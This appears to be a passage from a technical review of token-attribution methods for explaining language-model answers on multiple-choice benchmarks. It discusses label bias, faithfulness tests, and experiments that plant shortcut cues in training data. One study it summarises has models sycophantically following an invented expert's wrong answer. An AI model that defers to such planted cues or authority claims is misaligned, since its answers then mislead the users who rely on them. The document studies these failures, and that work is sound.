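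On GPQA, the researchers moved the correct option only in the test questions and left the examples unchanged, so these results are better evidence about label and position bias. Depending on the correct option's position, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored between 31.7% and 42.4% with letters and between 31.0% and 36.4% with dashes. Variance across positions was lower with dashes for 9 of the 13 models. Over five real benchmarks, it fell on average to a third of its value with letters, but it hardly changed on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question.

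On CommonsenseQA, the mean accuracy of gpt-oss-20b fell from 82.7% to 72.3%, which is more than the minimal loss Nowak and colleagues describe. Some of that drop probably occurred because the model lost the help of the rearranged examples, since with the original order it scored 74.3% with letters and 72.2% with dashes.

Replacing the option letters with dashes helps attribution because the model cannot favour a particular letter. But the attribution target must then be the option's text, which introduces problems of length, and the scores apply to the dashed prompt rather than the benchmark prompt. Position bias also remains, as Nowak and colleagues acknowledge.

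### Averaging over option orders

Another remedy is to keep the letters and ask each question with the options in several orders, so that each option appears under each letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* measures accuracy this way, placing the correct option in all four positions, so a model that always gives the same letter scores 25%. It does this for three sets of labels (12 prompts per question) and reports the lowest of the three accuracies.

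The photosynthesis item without the professor's line shows how averaging affects an attribution target. In the first set of invented logits, oxygen had 2, carbon dioxide 4, and helium and argon −1 each. Suppose these numbers reflect only the option texts, and the model adds 3 to the logit of whichever option is labelled A. The four rotations of the list then give the following margins.

| Options at A, B, C, D | Model's choice | Margin of oxygen over carbon dioxide | Margin of A over B |
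|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, carbon dioxide, helium, argon | Oxygen | +1 | +1 |
| Argon, oxygen, carbon dioxide, helium | Carbon dioxide | −2 | 0 |
| Helium, argon, oxygen, carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide | −2 | +3 |
| Carbon dioxide, helium, argon, oxygen | Carbon dioxide | −5 | +8 |
| **Average** | | **−2** | **+3** |

If the target follows the gases, the average over the four runs is −2, which equals carbon dioxide's lead without the bias. If the target follows the letters, the average over the same four runs is +3, which equals the bias.

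The choice also affects the score that the label "A." receives. Suppose an attribution method correctly assigns the bonus of 3 to this label. When the target is oxygen over carbon dioxide, the label scores +3 in the first order, 0 in the next two and −3 in the last, which averages to 0. That average is correct for a test that uses all four orders equally, but it is misleading for the original item, where the label decided the answer. Reports should therefore include the individual scores, or at least their range, with the average.

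Rotations don't separate label bias from position bias, because the first option is always labelled A. Separating them requires shuffling the letters too, as Wong and colleagues did. They found that this substantially changed how Qwen3-8B represents the options, while in Llama 3.2 3B the order of the list seemed to matter more than the letters. Rotations also keep most neighbouring options together, with carbon dioxide directly after oxygen in three of the four lists. Testing all 24 possible orders would fix this but take six times as much compute.

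Some items need other edits when their options are reordered. If the prompt includes the professor's line, the letter in it has to change so that it still refers to oxygen. Otherwise, the professor will recommend a different gas when the order changes. The letters in an option such as "both A and B" also have to be updated. The bias in this example is constant, but a real model's bias may be stronger when its confidence in the answer is low. In that case, averaging no longer cleanly separates the effect of the content from the effect of the label.

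### Excluding, grouping and contrasting

The easiest remedy is to exclude the formatting tokens, either by scoring all tokens and leaving these out of the heatmap, or by keeping these fixed and never scoring them. In the eight-version example, the Shapley values were −1.83 for the stem, +2.67 for the professor's line and +0.17 for the instruction. Leaving the instruction out of the heatmap doesn't change the other two scores. If the instruction is always present instead, the stem scores −2.5 and the professor's line +3.5, because they receive the instruction's share of the interactions. If a paper reports only that it "excluded formatting tokens", readers can't tell which method produced its scores.

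Excluding the labels also hides label bias. In the first order of the rotation example, the label contributes +3 and everything else contributes −2. A heatmap without labels would show only influences that favour carbon dioxide, although the model answered oxygen. Admoni and colleagues avoided this problem in their ECQA study by excluding chat markers and keeping the option letters.

Grouping tokens into segments makes the scores easier to read and reduces the number of runs. It also gives a word like "photosynthesis" one score, however many tokens it has. But the grouping can determine the main result, as Mohammadi shows with the 16 flight questions and Qwen 3.8 27B. The equal-credit column is simple arithmetic and assumes that four of the ten spans contain a price or travel time.

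| Grouping of the same prompts | Median share of the prices and travel times | Share under equal credit |
|---|---|---|
| 49 separate pieces | 19.1% | 8.2% |
| Ten spans, such as "costs $200" | 40.8% | 40% |
| The four values and one piece for everything else | 64.7% | 80% |

The share more than triples from the first row to the last, so one could describe the model as influenced mostly by formatting or mostly by the flights, depending on the row. The trend reverses when the share is compared with equal credit, because the values have more than twice their equal share in the first row and less than their equal share in the last. Changing the replacement for missing words, or explaining a probability instead of log-odds, mattered much less and kept the median between 16.4% and 24.6%.

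A group's score can also hide opposing effects among its members. A test item divides naturally into lines such as "A. Oxygen", but scoring a whole line combines the effect of the label with that of the answer text. To detect label bias, evaluators should score each label separately, even if they divide the rest of the prompt into large segments.

Finally, the analyst can compare the item with a neutral prompt of the same layout, for example one with the same instruction, labels and options but no specific question in the stem. If both prompts start with the same marker and the method gives it about the same score in each, subtracting the scores removes the first-token effect. Effects of the answer format largely cancel too. To isolate the effect of the professor's advice, the analyst could keep the original stem in the neutral prompt and replace only the advice with a line of similar length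 that doesn't mention an answer letter.

The subtraction also cancels any bias that is the same in both prompts, such as a preference for A, so the analyst has to report the neutral prompt's margin too, as with a blank stem. NonsenseQA applies this principle by keeping the layout, removing the meaning and measuring what is left.

It is also hard to know whether a prompt is neutral. Mohammadi warns that a model can respond strongly to a line of underscores, and random words may be just as unusual as input. Testing against several neutral prompts with different wording would show how much the result depends on the one chosen. If "A." scores highly against one and near zero against another, the score reflects the choice of neutral prompt as much as the model.

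## Do attribution methods find a cue that is known to be there?

Attribution methods can often find a planted cue if it is a word or a short phrase. But a method that works on one model can fail on another, and its success can depend on seemingly minor settings. The methods help much less when their users don't know which cue to look for, or when the cue is a relation between parts of the prompt.

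Planting a cue lets experimenters test an attribution method against a known answer. They insert the cue, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the method ranks the cue's tokens first. They must confirm the reliance because a cue that the model ignores should get a low score. Confirming it also makes the test one of faithfulness (whether the attribution reflects what the model uses) rather than plausibility (whether it looks right to people).

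### Shortcuts planted in text classifiers

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021, revised 2022), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted cues in the training data of two kinds of text classifier. They used BERT, an early transformer, and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in sequence. The three datasets contained short film reviews of about 20 tokens (SST2), film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% were toxic. The cues were artificial tokens that followed one of three rules.

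| Cue | Rule for the label |
|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1 |
| Token in context | The same, but only if a third special token is also in the text |
| Ordered pair | Both tokens are in the text, and the first one gives the label |

The altered texts enlarged each training set by 20%. For the two rules that involve several tokens, the researchers also put single cue tokens into ordinary texts, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

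They then tested the classifiers on new texts that all contained the cue. Accuracy was at least 99.7% in every case, while classifiers trained only on the original texts scored 50%, no better than guessing. Nothing else in the new texts predicted the label, so the classifiers with near-perfect accuracy must have used the cue.

Bastings and colleagues evaluated the rankings with two measures. *Precision@k* is the share of the k cue tokens that are among the k highest-scoring tokens. *Mean rank* is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find all the cue tokens. If a two-token cue is ranked 1st and 15th, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 15.

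The table shows precision on the long film reviews. Integrated gradients used mask tokens as the reference for BERT and unknown-word tokens for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 altered texts.

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
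| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The top two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn each token's gradient into one score. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, measures the gradient's size, while in the mean, positive and negative values cancel. With the norm, precision for BERT was 0.99 or higher on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and cue. For the LSTM, the norm usually found only one of the two cue tokens. On the Wikipedia comments with the token-in-context cue, finding both required going down to rank 26 on average.

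The precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the reference input. With a zero reference, its precision for BERT matched that of gradient × input to two decimals on all nine combinations, whether it took 100 or 1,000 steps, so the extra computation meant to fix saturation made no difference. For the single-token cue in long reviews, changing the reference from zeros to mask tokens raised precision from 0.59 to 0.99, while changing it to padding tokens lowered precision to 0.28. With mask tokens, explaining the probability instead of the logit reduced precision to 0.80.

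On the ordered pair in long reviews, LIME's precision for BERT rose from 0.44 with 100 altered texts to 0.70 with 1,000, and barely changed with 3,000.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for finding simple token cues in BERT. The L2 norm is less useful for a multiple-choice test because it has no sign. The results also come from only one training run per classifier. Every test text contained a cue that the classifier used, so the experiment couldn't reveal false alarms. A method that just highlighted strange tokens such as "#0" would also have done well.

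### Planted cues in images

Experiments on image classifiers did check for false alarms, and also tested whether people could use the results. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, using images that placed every bird against sky and every dog against bamboo. The network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the cue.

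One study compared the heatmaps of 15 attribution methods with two reference heatmaps, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. The first reference assigned all attribution to the background and none to the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and two variants of the gradient method scored below 0.08. The second reference weighted the background by the attribution for the same background without an animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this one, and the two gradient variants scored highest. Some of that agreement probably arises because the second reference is partly made from attribution scores.

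The maps did not lead people to clear decisions. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model. With gradient maps, the median rating was 2 for a model that relied on backgrounds and 4 for a normal model, but with integrated gradients it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the flawed model's maps highlighted unexpected parts of the image, but some recommended it anyway.

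In the follow-up, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had put in another class. They counted the model as spurious if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did so for every cue and class.

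They could therefore show the same tagged image to a model that used the tag and one that didn't. The table shows how similar each heatmap is to a map that highlights only the tag. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation modifies the gradient.

| Method | Hand X-rays: model uses tag | Hand X-rays: model doesn't | Dogs: model uses tag | Dogs: model doesn't |
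|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlight a visible tag when the model uses it. But on the dog photographs, they highlight it almost as much when the model ignores it, and the plain gradient highlights it slightly more when the model ignores it than when the model uses it. A highlighted cue is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it, unless one also knows how strongly the method highlights that cue in a model that ignores it. The blur is harder to detect than the tag, and none of the methods reliably reveals it.

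An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. Attribution methods score only what is in the input, so a heatmap of an untagged image can't highlight the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps of untagged images from spurious and normal models. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which they class as weak, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. But a difference doesn't show that a missing tag is the cause, and an engineer would rarely have a normal model for comparison.

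In a second study, some of the 200 participants were told about possible spurious cues and the others were not. The median rating of a spurious model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants knew about the cues. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The only lower median was 2, among informed participants who used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies, so the user has to name the suspected cue.

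Someone reading the photosynthesis prompt would probably notice the professor without a heatmap. A pattern across a whole benchmark, such as correct options that tend to be longer, is more like the hospital tag. An analyst has to suspect such a pattern before choosing which items to examine and what to compare them with.

### A hidden message in a long prompt

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on language models by hiding a message in a long irrelevant text. The message gave the password to an invented place, and a question at the end asked for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they calculated the share of total attribution that went to the system prompt, the message and the question, and treated everything else as irrelevant.

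One study tested seven methods: gradient norm, gradient × input, attention rollout, TokenSHAP, TDD, AtMan and AT2. In 1,000-token prompts, none of the six methods in its main table gave more than 22% of the credit to the relevant parts. Much of the rest went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". At 10,000 tokens, more than 94% of the credit went to irrelevant text.

The longer prompts contain ten times as many tokens, which makes the growth of this error less concerning. The table shows results for Mistral 7B. The ratios, calculated from the published shares, compare the average score of a relevant token with that of an irrelevant one.

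| Method | Share on relevant parts, 1,000 tokens | Share, 10,000 tokens | Ratio, 1,000 tokens | Ratio, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for all tokens | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient × input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| ABO (the proposed method) | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

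Relevant tokens stand out more in the longer prompt, but their share of the credit falls because thousands of small scores on irrelevant tokens add up. Attribution can still fail on long prompts. In Llama 2 7B, gradient × input gave the relevant parts 1.7% of the credit at 4,000 tokens, slightly less than the 1.9% they would get if credit were divided equally among tokens. A typical multiple-choice item is far shorter than any of these prompts, so fewer small scores add up.

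The answer key counts the question as relevant, so a method that gave all its credit to the closing words "Your answer is:" would get full marks without finding the message. The same rule would hide the problem of formatting tokens on a multiple-choice item. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the irrelevant text has no effect on the output. A correct answer doesn't prove this, because that text could change the password's probability without changing the answer.

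Their own method, attention bias optimization (ABO), adds an adjustable number αⱼ to the raw attention that the model gives to token j, in every head and layer. It then searches for the values that minimise

−log P(target | α) + λ Σ σ(αⱼ)

The first term rewards changes that make the target answer more likely. The second term keeps most values low, where σ maps each value to between 0 and 1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting αⱼ are the attribution scores. Across three models, ABO beat the best other method by 7.5 to 25 percentage points when the password was a single token, but it still assigned more than half of the attribution to irrelevant text.

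ABO measures which tokens would support the answer if the model attended more to them, but the model may not have used those tokens in the original run. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues put three contradictory passwords in the text. The model favoured the first, but switched to the second when they increased its attention to that one. Suppose the professor recommends the correct option, B, to a model that would choose B without the recommendation. More attention to the professor's line would probably make B even more likely, so ABO could give the line a high score even though it didn't change the answer.

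### What carries over to multiple-choice prompts

These experiments give some reason to expect that attribution can find a hint like the professor's line, which is a phrase in a fairly short prompt. They don't show which method to use, because the methods ranked differently on an LSTM and on BERT. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave language models a series of examples, only one of which revealed the rule. A simple method was best at identifying that example. Larger models were generally harder to interpret with gradient-based methods, which is discouraging for using those methods on today's much larger systems. These results are directly relevant to benchmark prompts that contain worked examples.

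The correct attribution is also less clear for a language model. The classifiers of Bastings and colleagues depended almost entirely on the cue, but a language model's answer also depends on what it learned in training, and a hint often doesn't change it. Experimenters therefore have to confirm for each item that the model relied on the hint. Even when it did, some of the attribution belongs to the stem. In the eight-version example, both the stem and the professor's line had sizeable Shapley values, so a test that required all the attribution to go to the hint would wrongly count this result as an error.

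### Cues that a highlight expresses badly

An attribution method can find the tokens in a cue without revealing the rule that links them to the label. In the ordered-pair experiment, "#0 … #1" and "#1 … #0" have opposite labels, but a perfect heatmap highlights the same two tokens in both. Bastings and colleagues chose cues made of words partly for this reason, and doubt that a person could recognise even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlights. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) similarly observes that heatmaps highlight words without showing how they are connected.

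A classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another may predict yes whenever the two share most of their words. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) points out that even a successful attribution would then highlight every token, which tells the reader very little. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) proposes that token highlights are most useful for shallow tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and less useful for tasks that require reasoning. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) tested attribution on logical relations between inputs and concluded that the methods work mainly on one feature at a time.

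Cues based on relations among options pose the same difficulty. Suppose a model adds 2 to the logit of whichever option has the most words, unless there is a tie. In the photosynthesis item, that option is carbon dioxide. Deleting either "Carbon" or "dioxide" creates a tie and removes the bonus, so leave-one-out gives each word a score of 2. Deleting "Oxygen", "Helium" or "Argon" doesn't change which option has the most words, so those words score 0, even though the cue is a comparison with them.

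A cue is even harder to highlight when it consists of something missing. Suppose the three wrong options end with a full stop, the correct one doesn't, and the model has learned to choose the odd one out. The missing full stop has no token, so at best a method can highlight the full stops in the other three options.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar gap between present and absent cues inside GPT-2 Small. It scored features of the model's internal activity, not tokens, on pairs of texts that differed only by an insertion or deletion. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so 0.5 is chance. It was 0.792 for inserted expressions of sentiment and 0.520 for deleted ones. This is one small model and one task, but one would expect methods that divide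 credit among things that are present to fail on deletions.

### Tests with lettered answers

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a format close to that of a multiple-choice test. They trained GPT-2 to label film reviews "A" for negative or "B" for positive, and arranged for one actor's name to appear only in negative reviews and another's only in positive ones. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but inserting the name from the negative reviews into positive ones reduced accuracy from 84% to 54%.

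The researchers then inserted either this name or a neutral one into 1,000 positive reviews and checked whether attribution scores could distinguish the two. LIME and their own method, which traces the margin between A and B through individual attention heads, distinguished them better than integrated gradients did. The neutral name is a useful control because a method that highlights every name would fail. But the test examined only the scores of names, so it shows that attribution can help someone confirm a suspicion about an actor, not that it would lead them to suspect the actor in the first place. GPT-2 is also a very old model, and the two labels never changed.

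Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on real multiple-choice items in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*. They took 285 MMLU questions and added an invented expert's credentials and the expert's claim that a wrong option was correct. They made one prompt for each of the three wrong options, which gave 855 prompts per layout. They tested five 8-billion-parameter models on six layouts, two of which had several experts. The models followed the expert in 34% to 96% of cases.

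Nguyen and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the logit of the chosen letter. They calculated the expert's share by dividing the total positive score on the expert's text by the total positive score on the expert's text and the question, leaving out the formatting. In 29 of the 30 combinations of model and layout, the average share was higher when the model followed the expert than when it answered correctly, and the difference was significant in 24. In four of the five models, the claim also made up more of the expert's share, relative to the credentials, when the model followed the expert.

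This is encouraging, but the choice of target alone could produce the difference. In the logit example from earlier, the professor's line gets +3 if the model answers A, as the professor recommends. If the model answers B despite the same influence, the line gets −1, which this measure counts as zero. The line then seems to matter only when the model follows it. Explaining the margin of the claimed option over the correct one in both groups would avoid this.

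The answer key is also incomplete, because Nguyen and colleagues counted every wrong answer that matched the expert's claim as following the expert, although a model might have made some of those mistakes anyway. They found that the first token of the prompt had the highest score in 0.1% to 37.4% of responses, depending on the model, and checked the effect of this by varying the opening text.

Using the highest-scoring tokens to adjust the models' internal activity made the models follow the expert less often in all 30 combinations. In the best case, the rate fell from 96% to 25%. For four of the five models, the best result was between 24% and 26%, about the same rate at which random guessing among four letters would match the expert's claim. A model that ignored the expert and answered 65% of the questions correctly would match the claim only about 12% of the time. Without the accuracy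 after the adjustment, we can't tell whether these four models became more independent or just less capable.

No published study appears to have compared several attribution methods on multiple-choice items with a planted cue, using a current model and confirming for each item that the cue changed the answer. Many of the materials already exist. *Lie to Me* provides several types of hint, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) adds hints to MMLU questions and records whether each one changed the model's answer. The latter paper tests whether models can explain their own behaviour, but its records could also be used to score attribution methods, with the unchanged answers showing how often a method flags a hint that didn't change the answer.

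## How can one check an attribution when the cue is unknown?

On an ordinary test item, nobody knows in advance which words the model used, so a heatmap can't be checked directly. Researchers can instead remove the highlighted words, or keep only those words, and see whether the model responds as the attribution scores predict. These tests can expose a bad attribution, but the result depends heavily on how the experimenter removes the words. A sensible-looking heatmap, or agreement between several methods, is weaker evidence that an attribution is correct.

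### Convincing heatmaps

A heatmap can be plausible without being faithful to how the model chose its answer. Suppose a model answers the photosynthesis question correctly, and a heatmap highlights "gas", "take in" and "photosynthesis". A biology teacher would find this convincing, but the model may have picked carbon dioxide because it has the longest name, and the attribution method may tend to give high scores to long or rare words.

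Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model would not need an explanation. They also object to scoring explanations against words that people marked as important, because those labels show how a person would solve the task, and a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its correct answers do.

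Proof that heatmaps help their users would not show that the attributions are correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because they would trust the model more when the heatmap looked sensible, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. An evaluator who used this system to look for spurious cues would find nothing suspicious in any item the model got right, including those where a cue had helped.

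### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (2019), a collection of language tasks in which people marked the text that supports each answer, made two tests of faithfulness standard. Let x be the whole prompt, r the highlighted text and p the probability of the model's original answer:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means the answer depended on the highlighted text. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the highlighted text alone produces nearly the same probability as the full input.

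In the eight-version example, the model answers A, as the professor recommends. The table compares a heatmap that highlights the professor's line with one that highlights the stem. The probabilities cover only A and B, and the four options always stay in place.

| Highlighted part | P(A), full prompt | P(A) without the part | P(A) with only the part | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
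| Professor's line | 73% | 5% | 73% | 68 points | 0 points |
| Stem | 73% | 95% | 12% | −22 points | 61 points |

The professor's line does well on both measures and the stem badly on both, although many readers would prefer a heatmap of the stem.

One measure alone can mislead when a prompt contains redundant evidence. If the professor and a friend both recommend A, and either hint is enough to make the model choose A, a heatmap that highlights only the professor's line gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0 but a poor comprehensiveness score, also 0.

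Comprehensiveness can also be circular, because for a single part it is the same calculation as leave-one-out with a probability as the target. A comparison of attribution methods that removes one part at a time will therefore always favour leave-one-out.

### Prompts with holes

Both measures are distorted if the model reacts to the gaps in the text as well as to the lost evidence. Suppose deleting three highlighted words lowers the probability of A from 73% to 40%, but deleting three random words lowers it to 45% on average. Only 5 of the 33 points are then specific to the highlighted words, and the other 28 could come from breaking the sentences.

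Sufficiency is even more vulnerable because it removes most of the prompt. On a lettered test, keeping only the highest-scoring 20% of tokens might delete the options, so "A" would no longer refer to anything. Deleting only from the stem and any added text makes more sense, since the options, labels and answer instruction then stay fixed.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into two conditions. *Agreement* requires the scores to predict the effect of an edit within a stated tolerance. *Validity* requires that the model's training included inputs like the edited ones. Without validity, a change in the output may show only how the model responds to unfamiliar text.

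Their solution is to change the training. Guide Labs trained its model Steerling-8B to fill in randomly masked tokens, so prompts with masks resemble its training data. This does not help explain existing models trained without masks, and retraining one would produce a different model. Two other papers from 2026 instead try to improve the tests for ordinary models.

### Keeping the same amount of text

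Two earlier tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, remove tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their attribution scores. In Soft-NS, which tests sufficiency, a token with a score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 stays in 80% of the runs, and its embedding is replaced with zeros in the rest. Soft-NC tests comprehensiveness by reversing the probabilities, so that high-scoring tokens are usually removed.

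Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D(keep)) / D₀

Soft-NC = D(remove) / D₀

D is the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. D₀ is the same distance when the whole prompt is replaced with zeros. High values are good on both tests.

Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more words and can do better for that reason alone. On long film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores reached a Soft-NS of 0.132, higher than all six established methods in the comparison, which ranged from 0.032 to 0.089.

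To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, which they choose so that the average score equals a fixed target π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

For example, the scores 0.81, 0.49, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.35. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The ranking stays the same, and every method now keeps half of the tokens on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results by the area under the curve.

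The corrected tests were run on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B. They covered two sets of film reviews, yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and two text-generation tasks. On the sufficiency test, random scores now came last on average for all three models, as they should.

The comprehensiveness test was less reassuring. On average, random scores beat three of the seven established methods on one of the smaller models, two of seven on the other, and three of six on the 70B model. Huang and Chan report that attribution methods have an advantage over random scores only when π is above 0.5. They cannot tell whether these tasks need that much context or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, this is a poor sign for finding a short cue such as the professor's line, because a good method should then have an advantage at small values of π.

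Huang and Chan's own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models. But they used the same measures to choose its number of layers for each dataset and model, which gives it an unfair advantage. On one of the smaller models, its lead also depends on BoolQ, where the values are several times larger than on the other tasks. Without BoolQ, attention and two other established methods would have higher averages.

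To test for a spurious cue on a multiple-choice item, one should calculate D only over the option letters. Otherwise, a method could score well by ranking the answer instruction first, because removing it makes a letter answer less likely. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that zero embeddings may still differ from any natural text.

### Comparing highlights with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, test whether highlighted tokens preserve a prediction better than the same number of random tokens. They keep the highest-scoring 20% and calculate how much of the prediction remains:

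retention = [s(kept tokens) − s(empty input)] / [s(full input) − s(empty input)]

Here s is the model's score for its original prediction. In one of their examples, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 78% probability of being positive. The probability is 72% with only the highlighted words, "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 50% with no text. The two words therefore retain 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the prediction. The program then draws 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. If the highlighted words retain more of the prediction than 46 of these sets do, their *win rate* is 92%. Random highlights would have a win rate of about 50%.

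Keeping a random set of tokens leaves text about as broken as keeping the highlighted set, so comparing the two cancels some of the effect of the damage. Basu and Chakraborty also remove the other tokens in two ways, by deleting them and by replacing them with text from other examples in the dataset, filtered to exclude words that give away the label. The replacement text looks more natural, but it can contain evidence of its own.

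They tested attention and gradient scores on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The main experiments use 500 examples from each of four English datasets: short film reviews, long film reviews, news topics, and e-SNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives some of the win rates for attention.

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Replacement |
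|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, long reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Mistral 7B, news topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |

For Llama on e-SNLI, attention appears highly faithful when tested by deletion but slightly worse than random when tested by replacement. This 44-point gap is the largest in the study. Across the three short-text datasets, the median difference was only 1.7 points in favour of deletion. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both versions and trusting a result more when they agree. However, both keep only the highlighted tokens, so neither would reveal an important second cue that the heatmap missed.

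Other settings also affect the results. For GPT-2 on e-SNLI, the win rate of gradient scores ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% depending on the wording of the prompt. On German texts, gradients did better than attention for GPT-2 when the test kept 10% of the tokens (54.5% against 47.2%) but worse when it kept 50% (42.0% against 66.6%). An analyst who tries several settings could easily find one that favours a preferred method.

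Basu and Chakraborty call an attribution anti-faithful if its win rate is below 50%. Under deletion, this was true of 18 of the 56 combinations of English dataset, model and method. These 18 are less worrying than the label suggests, because random highlights would fall below 50% about half the time, and 16 of the 18 win rates were between 40% and 50%. It is more worrying that 31 of the 56 win rates were between 40% and 60%, which means the highlighted words did about as well as random ones in more than half of the combinations.

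The study also tested whether faithful heatmaps are the ones that people find sensible. In e-SNLI, annotators marked the words that justify each label. Basu and Chakraborty measured the overlap between these words and the words highlighted in the heatmap, and correlated it with the win rate on each item. Across GPT-2, DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B, with both attribution methods, the six correlations ranged from −0.018 to 0.033, and none was significant.

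This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's view that human agreement cannot substitute for faithfulness, but it covers only one dataset. GPT-2 is also a weak test case. In the prompt-wording experiment, its accuracy on e-SNLI was 31% to 34%, about chance for three labels, so there may have been little reasoning to explain.

### When methods disagree

Attribution methods measure different quantities, but Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition offers a way to compare them, since each method should predict what an edit will do. If scores are additive, the predicted effect of removing several parts is the sum of their scores. The predictions for the eight-version example are as follows.

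| Parts removed | Actual fall in the margin of A over B | Prediction from leave-one-out | Prediction from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's line | 4 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Professor's line and instruction | 3 | 4 | 2.83 |
| Stem and professor's line | 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Stem and instruction | 0 | −2 | −1.67 |

Leave-one-out is exact for removing the professor's line alone, because it measures that removal directly. Shapley values are closer than leave-one-out for all three pairs, though both methods are far off for the stem and the instruction. So which method is more faithful depends on the edits one cares about.

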